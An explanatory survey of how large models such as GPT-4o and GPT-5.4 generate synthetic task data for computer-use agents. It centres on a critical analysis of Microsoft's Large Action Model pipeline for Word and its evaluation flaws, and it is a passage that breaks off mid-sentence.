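# Using GPT-4 and Later Models to Generate Training Data for Computer-Use Agents, and the Risks of Synthetic Instructions

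## What data does a computer-use agent learn from, and why do models write it?

A computer-use agent is an AI model that carries out tasks in ordinary software. A person types a request, such as booking a hotel room for certain dates, and the agent reads the screen, clicks, types and scrolls until it has finished or has to stop. Some researchers call it a GUI agent, after the graphical user interface of windows, buttons and menus it works through. Developers usually start from a model that already handles text and images, then train it further on recordings of tasks in real applications.

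Few such recordings of people exist, so developers use strong general-purpose models to generate similar records. The model invents a task and attempts it in a browser or on a virtual desktop, and a smaller model learns from the record. The first pipelines used GPT-4, and those in 2026 use models such as GPT-5.4. The method is cheap and fast, but an impossible task or a wrong click can end up in the training data as an example to follow.

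### What a recording contains

Developers call the full record of one attempt a trajectory. *OSReward* (2026), a study of models that grade such records, defines it as a task instruction followed by steps, each with a screenshot and the agent's thought and action. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from one of the small web agents they trained at Microsoft. The task was to reserve a room at the Legoland Hotel in Carlsbad, California, from October 30 to November 2 through the travel site Orbitz, and to report if no rooms were available. The agent took 16 steps, three of which appear below. The reasoning at step 1 paraphrases the agent's own words, but the plan and the other reasoning are illustrative, inferred from its actions.

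Plan: open Orbitz, find the hotel, enter the dates, check for rooms, report back.

| Step | Screen | Reasoning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bing home page | The task names Orbitz, so go straight to the site instead of searching for it | Open orbitz.com |
| 10 | Orbitz calendar, turned to October | The stay begins on October 30 | Click at (510, 654) |
| 16 | Search result for the hotel, with the notice "We are sold out" | There are no rooms, and the user wants to know if that happens | Stop and report that the hotel is sold out |

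The task shows the student what kind of request the actions serve. The plan teaches the order of the work, and since it is only text, a model can learn to write plans without using the software. The screens show the student what applications look like when the agent has to decide what to do, including things that no plan covered, such as the sold-out notice. The reasoning connects what is on the screen to what the agent does next, and the action supplies the exact click or keystroke. Step 16 also gives the student an example of giving up properly, which would be missing from a dataset in which every hotel had rooms.

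Even a large dataset recorded by people may need a model to add written reasoning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCUA*, trained agents on about 27,000 human trajectories that contained screens and actions but no written thoughts. This training produced a 4.4% success rate on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. The team then had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write the missing reasoning for each step, including reflections on earlier mistakes. Their largest agent later reached 45.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected edition of the benchmark. Model size and other parts of the recipe also changed, so the added reasoning doesn't explain the whole gain, but the team's ablations (tests that remove one ingredient at a time) suggest that the reflections were important.

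### How training uses the recording

Developers usually train computer-use agents with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce the outputs in its examples. Most apply it one step at a time. For Fara1.5, for example, Awadallah and colleagues treat every step as a separate training sample. The input contains the task, the earlier thoughts and actions, and the three most recent screenshots, and the model learns to predict the next thought and action.

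Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *OS-Genesis*, a pipeline that generates trajectories for phone and web agents, write the training as two losses, quantities that training tries to make small:

L₁ = −Σ log [ p(ℓ | s, h, c) · p(a | s, h, c, ℓ) ]

L₂ = −Σ log p(a | s, c, ℓ)

*s* is the current screen, *h* is the task, *c* is the history, *ℓ* is a short instruction for the step ("click the dropdown"), and *a* is the action. L₁ trains the agent to decide on the next step and then carry it out, while in L₂ the agent is given the step and learns only to carry it out.

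Neither formula has a term for whether the task succeeded. If the record contains a click on the wrong button, training makes that click more likely, so developers try to remove bad trajectories or bad steps first. Wang and colleagues kept their annotators' mistakes in the recordings but did not train the agent to imitate the steps that Claude flagged as wrong, so the agent sees the mistake in its history and learns only how to recover from it.

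Developers call a model that produces the recordings the teacher, and the model that imitates it the student. For Fara1.5, the teacher is GPT-5.4, and the students have 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), small enough for modest hardware. Besides being capable, a good teacher must work in ways the student can copy. Awadallah and colleagues barred GPT-5.4 from jumping straight to results through elaborate web addresses, because a smaller model would struggle to copy this and the recordings would skip the clicking that the student needed to learn.

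### Reading the screen and finding the button

Deciding to click a tab and finding it on the screen, which researchers call grounding, are separate skills, so an agent can have the right plan and still click in the wrong place. *Breaking the Data Barrier* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that has to find unlabeled issues in a code repository. The planning model first writes a thought (open the "Issues" tab, then filter) and then describes an action (click that tab in the main menu). A separate grounding model turns the description into a position, 0.12 of the way across the screen and 0.07 of the way down.

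The difficulty of grounding depends on what the agent sees. A screenshot shows it what a person would see and works across platforms, but grounding is harder because the agent must estimate an element's position in pixels. With the accessibility tree, a text list of the elements on the screen, the agent can pick an element from the list instead. Applications expose this tree mainly for screen readers and similar aids. Its contents depend on how the developers built the application, and Zhang and colleagues note that it is often noisy.

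The teacher and student can receive different inputs. In *Fara-7B*, the predecessor of Fara1.5, Awadallah, Lara and colleagues (2025) gave the teacher both the screenshot and the tree, but gave the student only screenshots. The teacher's choices may therefore depend on information the student never receives.

### Why human recordings are scarce

Language models could learn from text that people had already put on the internet. Awadallah and colleagues observe that people don't publish their clicks in the same way, so someone has to record them.

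The human datasets are substantial. Wang and colleagues collected 22,625 tasks on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, averaging 18.6 steps, and had people verify every one. The older web dataset Mind2Web has 2,350 tasks. *CUA-Suite* (2026) has about 10,000 tasks in 87 professional applications, with roughly 55 hours of video, and still describes the shortage of good human demonstrations as the bottleneck. In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) gathered 166 hours of human recordings, but to test models that judge agents, not to train agents. By comparison, the generated dataset used to train Fara-7B has 145,000 trajectories.

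Grounding is the exception because one screenshot can yield many labels. The dataset in *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) has 3.56 million labeled elements on 56,000 screenshots, or about 64 per screenshot. By contrast, a person has to complete a whole task to produce one trajectory.

The headline cost comparisons overstate how much money models save. *AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which describes a pipeline that chains simple subtasks into long ones, reports $0.60 per generated trajectory and compares this with 4.4 hours of human work per OSWorld task. Those hours went into building benchmark tasks, which takes more work than recording a demonstration. *TimeWarp* (2026), a study of web agents on changing versions of websites, provides a closer comparison. Standard human annotation in that study took 1 minute 57 seconds per goal, or about 65 cents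 at an assumed wage of $20 an hour. Awadallah and colleagues put the cost of a verified trajectory from their pipeline at about a dollar.

For short web tasks, models save money only when the record must contain plans and reasoning as well as clicks. *TimeWarp* estimates that adding these would multiply the human time several-fold. The saving is probably also larger for long tasks and for software that only trained people can use. A developer can also run thousands of model attempts at once without recruiting anyone.

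In 2024, Sun and colleagues compared agents trained on 1,000 human trajectories with agents trained on generated ones, which were cheaper. The agents trained on generated data achieved a little over 80% of the average success rate of those trained on human data.

### Where model-written instructions came from

Using models to write training data predates computer-use agents. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) started with 175 handwritten language tasks. In each round, they showed GPT-3 eight instructions, six written by people and two generated in earlier rounds, and prompted it for new ones. GPT-3 then wrote inputs and answers for the new instructions, and a filter removed near-duplicates, leaving 52,445 instructions. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on its own output raised its score on unseen language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, measured by overlap with reference answers. This was close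 to the 40.8 scored by an OpenAI model trained on human-written data.

One of the authors then checked 200 of the instructions by hand, with one example for each:

| Question | Yes |
|---|---|
| Does the instruction describe a valid task? | 92% |
| Is the input appropriate? | 79% |
| Is the output acceptable? | 58% |
| Are all three valid? | 54% |

GPT-3 was much better at inventing a sensible request than at fulfilling it. Training on its examples still helped, which the paper attributes to most of the faulty ones having the right format or being partly correct. That explanation seems weaker for software tasks. A partly wrong paragraph still shows what an answer looks like, but a wrong click can open a different page, and every later step in the recording starts from that page.

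*WizardLM* (2023) made the instructions harder. Its method, Evol-Instruct, had ChatGPT rewrite 52,000 existing instructions over four rounds, until the collection reached 250,000. Five kinds of rewriting increased the difficulty: adding constraints, deepening the question, making it more concrete, requiring more reasoning steps and complicating the input. A sixth produced a new and rarer instruction in the same domain. In human comparisons, a model trained on 70,000 of the evolved instructions beat Vicuna, a chatbot trained on 70,000 conversations that users had shared. Its win rate was 12.4 percentage points higher than Vicuna's on the test set built for *WizardLM* and 3.8 points higher on Vicuna's own test set.

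The filter for failed rewrites removed only instructions that added nothing to the original, copied phrases from the rewriting prompt, or drew a short apology or an empty reply. It did not check whether the answers were right. This is often tolerable for text, since most questions can still be answered with another constraint added. In software, an extra constraint can call for a menu item that the program lacks, and the rewriting model cannot detect this unless someone shows it the program. Microsoft's GPT-4 pipeline for Windows agents had to handle such mismatches between written requests and real applications.

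### Which GPT-4, and which models now

Three OpenAI models with similar names recur in this literature. GPT-4, released in March 2023, worked only with text for most users, so it could write tasks and plans or choose elements from an accessibility tree. GPT-4V, from September 2023, added image input, so it could read screenshots. GPT-4o, from May 2024, was a new model trained on text, images and audio together. Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o both to carry out tasks and to grade the results.

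In 2025, Xie and colleagues had GPT-4.1 choose each action and a second OpenAI model, specialized in computer use, find the coordinates. In 2026, GPT-5 recorded the attempts for *TimeWarp*, and GPT-5.4 recorded them for Fara1.5. The change of teacher matters because failed attempts are usually wasted. In tests by Sun and colleagues, GPT-4o completed only about 16% of WebArena tasks. On a different benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, the GPT-5.4 teacher completes 83%, up from 67% for the multi-agent system it replaced. Findings about the quality of GPT-4-era data may therefore not apply to data made in 2026.

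Five benchmarks supply most of the scores in this field:

- WebArena sets tasks on self-hosted working websites, including a shop, a forum and a code repository, and scripts check the outcome, for instance by looking up a database record.
- AndroidWorld sets everyday phone tasks in an Android emulator.
- OSWorld sets tasks in real desktop applications on a virtual machine, again with a checking script for each task.
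- Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 popular live websites, and a model judge scores the attempts.
- WebVoyager also uses live websites, among them Apple, GitHub and Allrecipes, with GPT-4o as the usual judge.

Scores on the last two depend on the judge as well as the agent, and the websites themselves change from day to day.

### The chain of production

Most pipelines write a task, record an attempt at it, check the attempt, and train on it. In Fara-7B's pipeline, up to 29% of the proposed tasks were impossible to achieve or to verify before Awadallah and colleagues imposed criteria on the task-writing model. Examples include a request to make a phone call or to book a flight with no destination. Attempts failed far more often. In one group of single-item shopping tasks, 75% of attempts broke down partway and only 9% passed the check.

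The stages also depend on one another. A checker compares the recording with the task, so a vague task makes the check unreliable even when the recording is sound. Fine-tuning doesn't test again whether the recording succeeded, so the student model learns from whatever the checker accepts.

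## How did GPT-4 turn help pages into training data for a Windows agent?

A team at Microsoft built a pipeline that starts with help pages and ends with a trained Windows agent. *Large Action Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage and includes the prompts. The trained model, which the team calls a large action model (LAM), is a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It works inside UFO, Microsoft's software for operating Windows applications. The team released a first version of the work in December 2024 (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) and changed some of the figures for the journal version of July 2025.

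Help pages contain much of what a Windows agent needs to know, but the agent cannot act on them directly. For example, a page on highlighting has instructions to select some text and click a button, but they don't specify which text or which document. So the team first collected plans and then turned some of them into clicks in real Word files.

### Collecting the plans

The plans came from Microsoft's own documentation, from WikiHow articles about Windows programs, and from a 1% sample of the past year's Bing queries that named an application such as Word or Excel. The queries were meant to cover tasks that people ask about but the manuals leave out. GPT-4o extracted each task and its steps from the pages as a record in JSON, a text format with named fields. One record gives a four-step plan for adding a border to a page in Word, which begins at Design > Page Borders and ends with OK.

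GPT-4o had to invent more when it worked from search queries. It rewrote each query as a full request and presumably wrote the plan too, since a query contains no steps. The three sources together gave 29,182 records. Wang and colleagues don't break this number down, so the share based on text written by people is unknown.

GPT-4o then wrote harder variants of these tasks, a method the team borrowed from *WizardLM*. Each variant could add at most 20 words and had to remain possible on Windows. In the team's example, a request for a drop-down list in Excel became a request for a dependent one, where the choice in the first list determines the options in the second. GPT-4o's plan was to arrange the items in two columns, name the ranges, build the first list with Excel's Data Validation feature, and link the second list to it with the INDIRECT function.

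The usual approach uses INDIRECT, which treats the text in a cell as the name of a range, so choosing "Fruit" in the first list can fill the second list from a range named Fruit. But this works only if the ranges have the same names as the items in the first list, and the published steps don't mention that. A person who followed them literally could end up with an empty second list.

The variants added 47,490 tasks, for a total of 76,672, so GPT-4o generated at least 62% of the planning data. The team instructed GPT-4o to write correct and actionable plans but did not test them at this stage. Removing duplicates cut just 179 of 76,851 tasks, because the filter caught only near-identical ones.

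### Tying a plan to a document

The table shows how the team's running example, the task of highlighting text, moves through the pipeline. The last two rows are inferred from the team's prompts and templates, because the published example stops once the program has found the button.

| Stage | "Highlight text" at this stage |
|---|---|
| Plan | Select the text, then click the highlight button |
| Instantiation | The task becomes: highlight "Hello World" in template.doc. The actions are a call to `select_text` and a click on a control named "Highlight" |
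| Execution | The program finds a control named "Text Highlight Color", number 37 in Word's list, and clicks it |
| Judgment | GPT-4o sees that the words now have a yellow highlight, and answers "yes" |
| Training data | Two samples: select the text and continue; click control 37 and finish |

Instantiation, the team's word for making a plan specific, starts with a template. The team prepared Word files as templates, with short descriptions such as "A doc with a chart". According to Microsoft's *Instantiation*, a documentation page for the released code, the program picks the file whose description is closest in meaning to the task, or a random file if the matching fails.

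In a single call, GPT-4 then makes the task more specific and writes a complete sequence of actions. Its input is the task, the plan, the contents of the document, a list of the buttons and fields in the window, and a list of functions it may use.

Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the steps from a help page along with the task because they expected it to hallucinate if it had only the task, for instance by naming buttons that don't exist. With the steps in the prompt, GPT-4 mostly has to translate them into actions. That seems reasonable, but the team did not compare the two approaches, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The protection against hallucination is also weaker for the evolved tasks, because GPT-4o made up their steps.

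The prompt also allowed some guessing. If GPT-4 needed a control and none on the list was suitable, it was to enter "a possible control name". Some guessing is hard to avoid when a model plans every action in advance, because many of Word's buttons appear only after another click.

The requirement that the new task be achievable with the available controls and functions probably did more to shape the data. GPT-4 could meet it by making the task smaller. One test task reads "Navigate to the Insert tab in Word as the initial step", then says the aim is to insert two images side by side. A single click completes the task without inserting an image. A training task asks the agent to try to reach the font settings "within the limitations of the available controls", which a user would not type.

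At this point, the released code runs another model check to reject unsuitable tasks. In Microsoft's example, the model approves a task because it is specific, basic and possible without outside resources. A request to open a tab meets all three conditions.

### Running and judging the actions

A program carries out the actions in Word without a model. If it can't find a control, it discards the task. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this removes tasks in which a later action depends on the result of an earlier one, because GPT-4 never sees that result. The remaining tasks are short, with 3,959 steps across the 1,757 trajectories used for training, or about 2.3 each. The human recordings in *OpenCUA* averaged 18.6 steps.

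The run in Word is a weaker test than it sounds. In the code published in Microsoft's *Execution*, the program stops if no control has the right name. But if the control exists and clicking it causes an error, the program ignores the error and marks the step as successful.

The highlighting example contains a mistake that this test would miss. The task is to highlight "Hello World", but the published action selects "text to edit". This is probably a slip in the figure, since the released code's example also uses "text to edit" as sample text. If a real record had the same mismatch and the document contained both phrases, the program would highlight the wrong one without reporting an error.

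The team uses GPT-4o to catch such cases. The model receives the request, the actions, screenshots from before and after, and the changes in the document's XML, the markup in which Word stores text and formatting. The XML shows whether the highlight property is attached to "Hello World" or, as in the mistaken run, to other words. GPT-4o answers "yes", "no" or "unsure", and the team keeps only the trajectories marked "yes".

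Word is a favorable test case because its XML shows exactly what an agent changed, and few applications offer such a precise record. Opening a tab doesn't change the document, though, so for that kind of task GPT-4o has to rely on the screenshots and the list of controls.

GPT-4o also rates each task as "ambiguous", "over-detailed" or "good", and the prompt defines step-by-step descriptions as over-detailed. But the team decides whether to keep a trajectory based only on GPT-4o's answer about whether the task was completed. This may be why requests to click on a particular tab stayed in the data.

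Microsoft's *Result schema* contains a complete record for another task, turning a line of text into a bulleted list. The whole process took 44 seconds, including 16 for instantiation, 6 for the run in Word and 9 for the judgment. Wang and colleagues report that the whole dataset took 50,000 model calls and cost about $2,500, and estimate that human annotation would have cost over $20,000. The $2,500 works out to a little over a dollar per successful trajectory, about the same as for Fara1.5, whose tasks were much longer.

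The pipeline produced 2,192 successful trajectories. The team doesn't report how many tasks it tried, but it later drew 2,284 tasks from the failures, so at most about half of the attempts succeeded.

### Four phases of training

In the first phase, Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on the 76,672 task-plan pairs to write plans. The first version of their paper reports a test on 15,334 tasks, with GPT-4o as the judge. Mistral-7B's plans solved 82.2% of the tasks, compared with 84.5% for GPT-4o's. Mistral-7B's plans also had fewer unnecessary steps, with 54.7% of steps matching one in the reference plan, compared with 28.2% for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o had written most of the reference plans under an instruction to be concise, so the difference in matching steps may reflect that instruction more than planning ability.

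In the second phase, the team taught the model to act by training it to reproduce each action in 1,757 of the 2,192 trajectories. They kept the other 435 for testing. LAM works from text alone. At every step it receives the list of controls, the request, the earlier actions and its previous plan, and it returns the next action, the remaining plan, and a status indicating whether the task is finished.

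For the third phase, the team gave the model 2,284 tasks that GPT-4o had failed. It succeeded on 496, or 22%, and the team added recordings of these successes to the training data. The result is weaker evidence than it appears that the model had surpassed GPT-4o, because the data pipeline had GPT-4 write every action before the first click, while the model could look at the window after each action and change course. GPT-4o might have completed many of the same tasks if it had been able to do the same.

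The fourth phase used reinforcement learning, which makes actions more or less likely according to a score. The team first trained a reward model to provide the scores. Every step of a successful trajectory counted as +1, and every step of a failed one as −1, including any correct steps before the mistake. The reward model learned by minimizing its squared error, so its best prediction for a given step is

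r = (+1) · p + (−1) · (1 − p) = 2p − 1

where *p* is the share of cases in which a trajectory with that step succeeded. If opening the Review tab usually leads to success, the step still gets a good score despite a few failures. But with only a few thousand trajectories, many steps are too rare to average out in this way.

The team then trained LAM on the 1,788 attempts that had failed in the third phase, using an algorithm called PPO. It raises the quantity

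min( ρ · Â, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â )

averaged over the recorded steps. Here *ρ* is the probability that the new model gives to an action divided by the probability that the old model gave to it, and *Â* is the action's advantage, a measure of how much better than expected it was according to the reward model. The clipping removes the incentive to move far from the old model in one update. The training was offline, meaning that LAM did not try anything new in Word during this phase.

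### What the agent scored

The team tested LAM in two ways on the same 435 Word tasks. In the offline test, the model predicted the recorded action for each recorded situation, and a task counted as a success only if every step matched. In the online test, the agent operated Word, and GPT-4o judged the outcome.

| Model | Offline success | Online success | Seconds per task, online |
|---|---|---|---|
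| LAM (text only) | 81.2% | 71.0% | 30 |
| GPT-4o, text only | 67.2% | 63.0% | 86 |
| GPT-4o with screenshots | not tested | 75.5% | 96 |
| GPT-4o mini, text only | 61.2% | 57.8% | 35 |
| GPT-4o mini with screenshots | not tested | 66.7% | 46 |

The 75.5% comes from the results table. The text gives 76.5% for the same test, and the journal version did not correct this.

LAM's offline score rose most when it was trained to imitate GPT-4's successful trajectories. It completed 35.6% of the tasks after the planning phase alone and 76.8% after this training. The third phase raised the score to 79.3%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 81.2%. On 435 tasks, the last two gains amount to about 11 and 8 tasks, and Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs, so either gain could be due to chance. They also did not train a model on the trajectories without the planning phase, so it is unclear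 how much the 76,672 plans helped.

The speed advantage is more certain, because measuring it does not require a judge. LAM finished tasks almost three times as fast as GPT-4o with the same text input. The two ran on different hardware, but a company choosing between running its own small model and using a large one through an API faces the same difference.

The team's claim that LAM surpasses GPT-4o holds only when GPT-4o works without screenshots. With screenshots, which users would normally provide for this job, GPT-4o scored 4.5 points higher than LAM.

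### Why the offline lead is too large

The offline test measures agreement with the pipeline's own recordings. Wang and colleagues defend this by arguing that most Word tasks follow one standard route and that departing from it often leads to errors. But Word has several ways to do many things. For example, a user can make text bold with a button or a keyboard shortcut. Unlike GPT-4o, LAM had trained on 1,757 recordings from the same pipeline and had learned which route they tended to take.

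LAM had also learned when the recordings stop. It gave the correct status 99.0% of the time, compared with 65.3% for GPT-4o. If the task is to open the Insert tab as the initial step towards inserting two images, the recording presumably ends after one click. A model that went on to insert the images would fail the test, although many users would prefer that.

The team describes a typical failure in which LAM, given a word-count task, opened the Review tab and stopped without clicking Word Count. LAM may have learned to stop early from training tasks that end as soon as a tab is open, though the team did not investigate the cause.

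LAM's lead over text-only GPT-4o fell from 14 points to 8 in the online test, where any route can succeed. Some of the 6 points it lost were probably credit for following the recordings.

The offline figures for the other models also contain an error. A step is supposed to count as a success only if the object, operation and status are all correct, so the step success rate can't be higher than the status accuracy. Yet the journal version reports a step success rate of 68.8% and a status accuracy of 65.3% for GPT-4o, and 69.3% and 59.4% for OpenAI's o1-mini. The first version gave GPT-4o the same step success rate with a status accuracy of 52.1%. The team may have left out the status when it scored these models, which would have raised their success rates. The error therefore doesn't explain LAM's lead, but it makes the exact size of the lead unreliable.

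### Testing on tasks the pipeline had already solved

All 435 test tasks came from the 2,192 successes. For each task, GPT-4 had written a working sequence of actions, the pipeline had found every named control in Word, and GPT-4o had approved the result. The online score of 71.0% is therefore a success rate on tasks that the pipeline had already completed once. Before the test, the pipeline had filtered out most requests that were impossible, too vague to act on, or dependent on something the agent learns halfway through.

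This raises the scores of all the models, and a later Microsoft dataset gives some idea of how much. *GUI-360°* (Mu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o attempt tasks in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and reported its success rate before removing the failures. GPT-4o completed 16.65% of the Word tasks, although a model had already screened them for feasibility and GPT-4o could see the screen at every step. On LAM's test tasks, GPT-4o with screenshots completed about 75%. The tests also differ in ways other than selection, since the successful Word trajectories in *GUI-360°* are longer, averaging 7.4 steps, and its judge required every part of a task to be complete. Still, a user who gave LAM ordinary requests should expect a success rate much lower than 71%.

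LAM got 86.2% of individual steps right offline. If mistakes were independent, it would complete about 33% of tasks with 7.4 steps (0.862 to the power of 7.4). The real figure would be higher because mistakes tend to cluster in the harder tasks, but an agent with this accuracy per step still looks far better on two-step tasks than on longer ones.

The test tasks are also close to the training tasks. To show that the two sets differ, the team compared each test instruction with its closest training instruction using ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences, and found an average of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. But differently worded instructions can require the same action. In one published pair, the test task is to click on the Insert tab to begin inserting a paragraph automatically, and the training task is to navigate to the Insert tab to begin inserting a symbol. The team calls such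 pairs functionally distinct, yet the same click completes both. The online test also reused the document templates from training, so it never tested the agent on an unfamiliar document.

The test tasks may also have been used in training. Wang and colleagues write that the model never saw them in training, but they describe the third phase's data as 496 new trajectories plus the original 2,192. That total of 2,688 includes the 435 set aside for testing. The reward model's 4,476 trajectories add up in the same way. Either the team described its data loosely, or the last two phases included the test tasks. If the test tasks were included, the 79.3% and 81.2% are inflated, but the 76.8% from the second phase is not, and it is well above GPT-4o's 67.2%.

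### GPT-4o as author, filter and grader

GPT-4o wrote most of the plans, decided which trajectories to keep, and graded the online test, so the filter and the grader miss the same kinds of mistakes. Suppose GPT-4o tends to miss cases in which an agent formats the whole paragraph instead of one sentence. Trajectories with this mistake then pass the filter, LAM learns to make it, and GPT-4o misses it again in the test. The score stays high, and only a different judge would reveal the mistake.

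For the journal version, the team had three people review 100 attempts, and they agreed with GPT-4o's judgments 91% of the time. This is less reassuring than it sounds because the reviewers accepted 83.3% of the attempts, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed with them about 83% of the time. If GPT-4o is wrong on 9% of the 435 tasks, it misjudges about 39 of them, which is more than LAM's online lead of about 35 tasks over text-only GPT-4o.

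The errors don't necessarily favor LAM. The reviewers' acceptance rate was higher than any success rate in the online test. The 100 attempts may have been easier than average, or GPT-4o may be stricter than people. The study doesn't separate wrongly accepted attempts from wrongly rejected ones, though only the wrongly accepted ones end up in training data.

A judge may also prefer the style of a model that it helped to train. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of Mistral-7B on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o and another on answers from Google's Gemini 1.5, then had both teachers compare the two students. Each teacher tended to favor its own student, giving it a win rate that was on average 23.6% higher than the mean of the two teachers' win rates for that student. When the researchers paired GPT-4o with Meta's Llama 3.3 instead, the effect was close to zero.

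LAM has the same base model and judge, but the bias is probably smaller in Word. Li and colleagues tested chat answers and found the strongest effect on subjective questions, whereas whether a sentence is highlighted is a matter of fact that GPT-4o can check in the XML. LAM's main competitor in the online test was also GPT-4o itself, so any bias toward its own style could have helped either side. The shared blind spots are a greater concern because they favor LAM, which, unlike GPT-4o, was trained on trajectories that this judge had approved.

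### Only Word

The planning data covered several Windows applications, but all the trajectories and action success rates come from Word. Wang and colleagues mention an Excel task that LAM failed, opening a tab instead of working in the cells, but give no score for Excel. They present the method as general and suggest that it could extend to video games and robots wherever a developer can run actions, observe them and check the results.

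Word makes it unusually easy to find controls and check what an action changed. Windows supplies a list of named controls, so LAM does not have to find them in an image, and the document's XML shows exactly what changed. For an application that draws its own interface and stores its files in a closed format, a developer would have to replace both the control list and the XML check, and the replacements would probably make more mistakes.

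Much office work also moves between programs, for example from an email to a spreadsheet and back. *WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark of professional Windows tasks, tested much newer agents on such work. They performed well within a single application, but their success rates dropped sharply when a task involved several, and the best model completed only about 20% of the tasks. LAM's results don't cover work across programs, because all of its trajectories stay within Word.

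## In what other ways are tasks and trajectories generated?

Microsoft's pipeline started from written help, so it could cover only what someone had documented or searched for. Other developers start from a screenshot, an agent's own exploration, short tasks joined into long ones, or recordings of people. The starting point largely determines which mistakes get into the data. A model that invents tasks before using the software often produces tasks the software can't do. If an agent uses the software first and a model describes the task afterwards, the task is usually possible, but it may be one nobody would want done.

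*ANCHOR* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of desktop training data, discusses a test task in which the agent must make LibreOffice, a free office suite, save automatically every three minutes. The setting is hard to find. The agent has to open Tools, then Options, then Load/Save, then General, and change a field labeled "Save AutoRecovery information every".

### Inventing tasks from the start screen

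The simplest method is to show a model an application's first screen, ask it for tasks, and have an agent attempt them. With LibreOffice, the model would see an empty page and a toolbar, and would probably suggest typing a heading or making some text bold. It might also suggest turning on the AutoSave switch, which Microsoft Word has but LibreOffice doesn't.

*NNetNav* (Murty, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples from websites. A request to delete the first post in a Reddit forum suits the site, but it isn't always possible, presumably because most users can delete only their own posts. The model also misses some possible tasks. If it sees only the home page of a code-hosting site, it can't ask what Eric Bailey contributed to a project called byteblaze, because it has no way of knowing that either exists.

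Removing failed attempts eliminates many impossible tasks, but also difficult ones. Xie and colleagues measured this effect by asking a model for desktop tasks of three lengths and keeping those their agent could complete. The agent completed 64% of the tasks meant to take 5 to 10 actions, 33% of those meant to take 10 to 20, and 11% of those meant to take 20 to 30. Another agent then completed 60% of the remaining short tasks and 48% of the remaining long ones. The remaining long tasks were therefore not much harder than the short ones, and a student trained on them would see few examples of difficult tasks.

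### Exploring first and naming the task afterwards

An alternative is to let an agent click around and then ask a model what task the clicks would accomplish. *BAGEL* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2024) is an early version of this that uses Google's PaLM-2. An agent first explores a web page without a goal. A labeler, which is the same model with a different prompt, then writes an instruction that fits what the agent did. The agent starts again and tries to follow the instruction, and the labeler describes the new attempt. This repeats for up to five rounds, stopping early if the model, given another prompt, judges that the instruction and the attempt match.

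The effect of one round is

p_k(τ) = Σ p_{k−1}(τ′) · p_label(g | τ′) · p_agent(τ | g)

where the sum runs over all earlier trajectories *τ′* and all instructions *g*. The first factor is the probability of *τ′* before the round, the second is the probability that the labeler describes it as *g*, and the third is the probability that the agent produces the new trajectory *τ* when it receives *g*. Aimless clicking becomes rarer with each round because it is hard to describe and then repeat. The same should happen to anything the agent finds difficult, so the method probably drifts toward tasks that the agent can already do.

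Murty and colleagues put the most relevant of these examples in the agent's prompt rather than training a model on them. They tested the agent on ten hard tasks from MiniWoB++, a set of small practice web pages. It scored 46.8 without examples. After a single pass, scores were similar whether the examples began with exploration (53.0) or with invented tasks (52.0). Repeated rounds of correction helped more when the examples began with exploration, raising the scores to 61.0 and 56.0 respectively.

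NNetNav, from later in 2024, produced enough data for training. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, plays a type of user and explores a website for up to 40 actions. After every four actions, the labeler describes a task that the actions so far would accomplish, and a judge decides whether the description fits. If it does, the program saves the task and the actions as an example and lets the agent continue. Otherwise, it ends the exploration. The reasoning is that a sensible long task usually consists of sensible shorter ones, so if the first eight actions don't accomplish a sensible task, continuing for another eight probably won't help.

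In LibreOffice, the labeler might write "open the Load/Save settings" after four actions and "save recovery information every three minutes" after eight. Murty and colleagues call such tasks feasible by definition, since the agent has just done them. But the labeler can misdescribe what happened, and exploration also produces tasks of little use, such as opening the Options window and closing it again.

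The actions recorded during exploration are rarely the best way to complete the task that the labeler later names. The researchers therefore had the model replace the action at each recorded screen with one that suits the task, but the next screen still shows the result of the original action. They also had the model attempt each task twice more from scratch and kept the best of the three trajectories, which avoids this mismatch when the best one is a new attempt.

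The final dataset had just over 10,000 examples from 20 websites. Training on examples from WebArena's own sites raised the smaller Llama-3.1-8B's score on WebArena from 1.0% to 16.3%, slightly above GPT-4's 14.1%. Training on examples from live websites raised its WebVoyager score from 4.4% to 35.2%. The model trained only on live websites reached just 9.5% on WebArena, which suggests that the gains depended heavily on having explored the sites used in the test. The 16.3% is therefore a better guide to how the method works on sites the developer can explore in advance than on unfamiliar ones.

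### OS-Genesis: from one click to a whole task

Sun and colleagues explore more systematically, but a model writes each task after they have observed only one step of it. A script clicks, types and scrolls through the elements of an app or website, using GPT-4o only to generate suitable text for input fields. Each action produces a triple: the screen before, the action, and the screen after.

GPT-4o then receives the two screens, with a red box around the element the script used, and describes the small step. It also proposes a larger goal that the step could belong to. For example, if a click opens a dropdown menu, the small step is "click the dropdown to display options" and the larger goal might be to configure the application's settings. GPT-4o then attempts the larger goal from the beginning, and this attempt becomes the trajectory.

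OS-Genesis tested its method on phones and websites, but the method would work similarly in LibreOffice. The script would at some point click Options, and GPT-4o would see the settings window open. It could then propose changing how often the program saves, a task that a model looking at an empty page would probably miss. Seeing the result of a click makes impossible tasks less likely, but GPT-4o could still propose them because it would be guessing what the other panels contain. In NNetNav, by contrast, the agent has already carried out the whole task when the labeler names it.

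**Scoring and sampling.** GPT-4o also scores the attempts from 1 to 5 for completion and coherence, based on the task, the list of steps and the last three screenshots. The team does not discard the low scores. The probability of drawing trajectory *i* at each training step is

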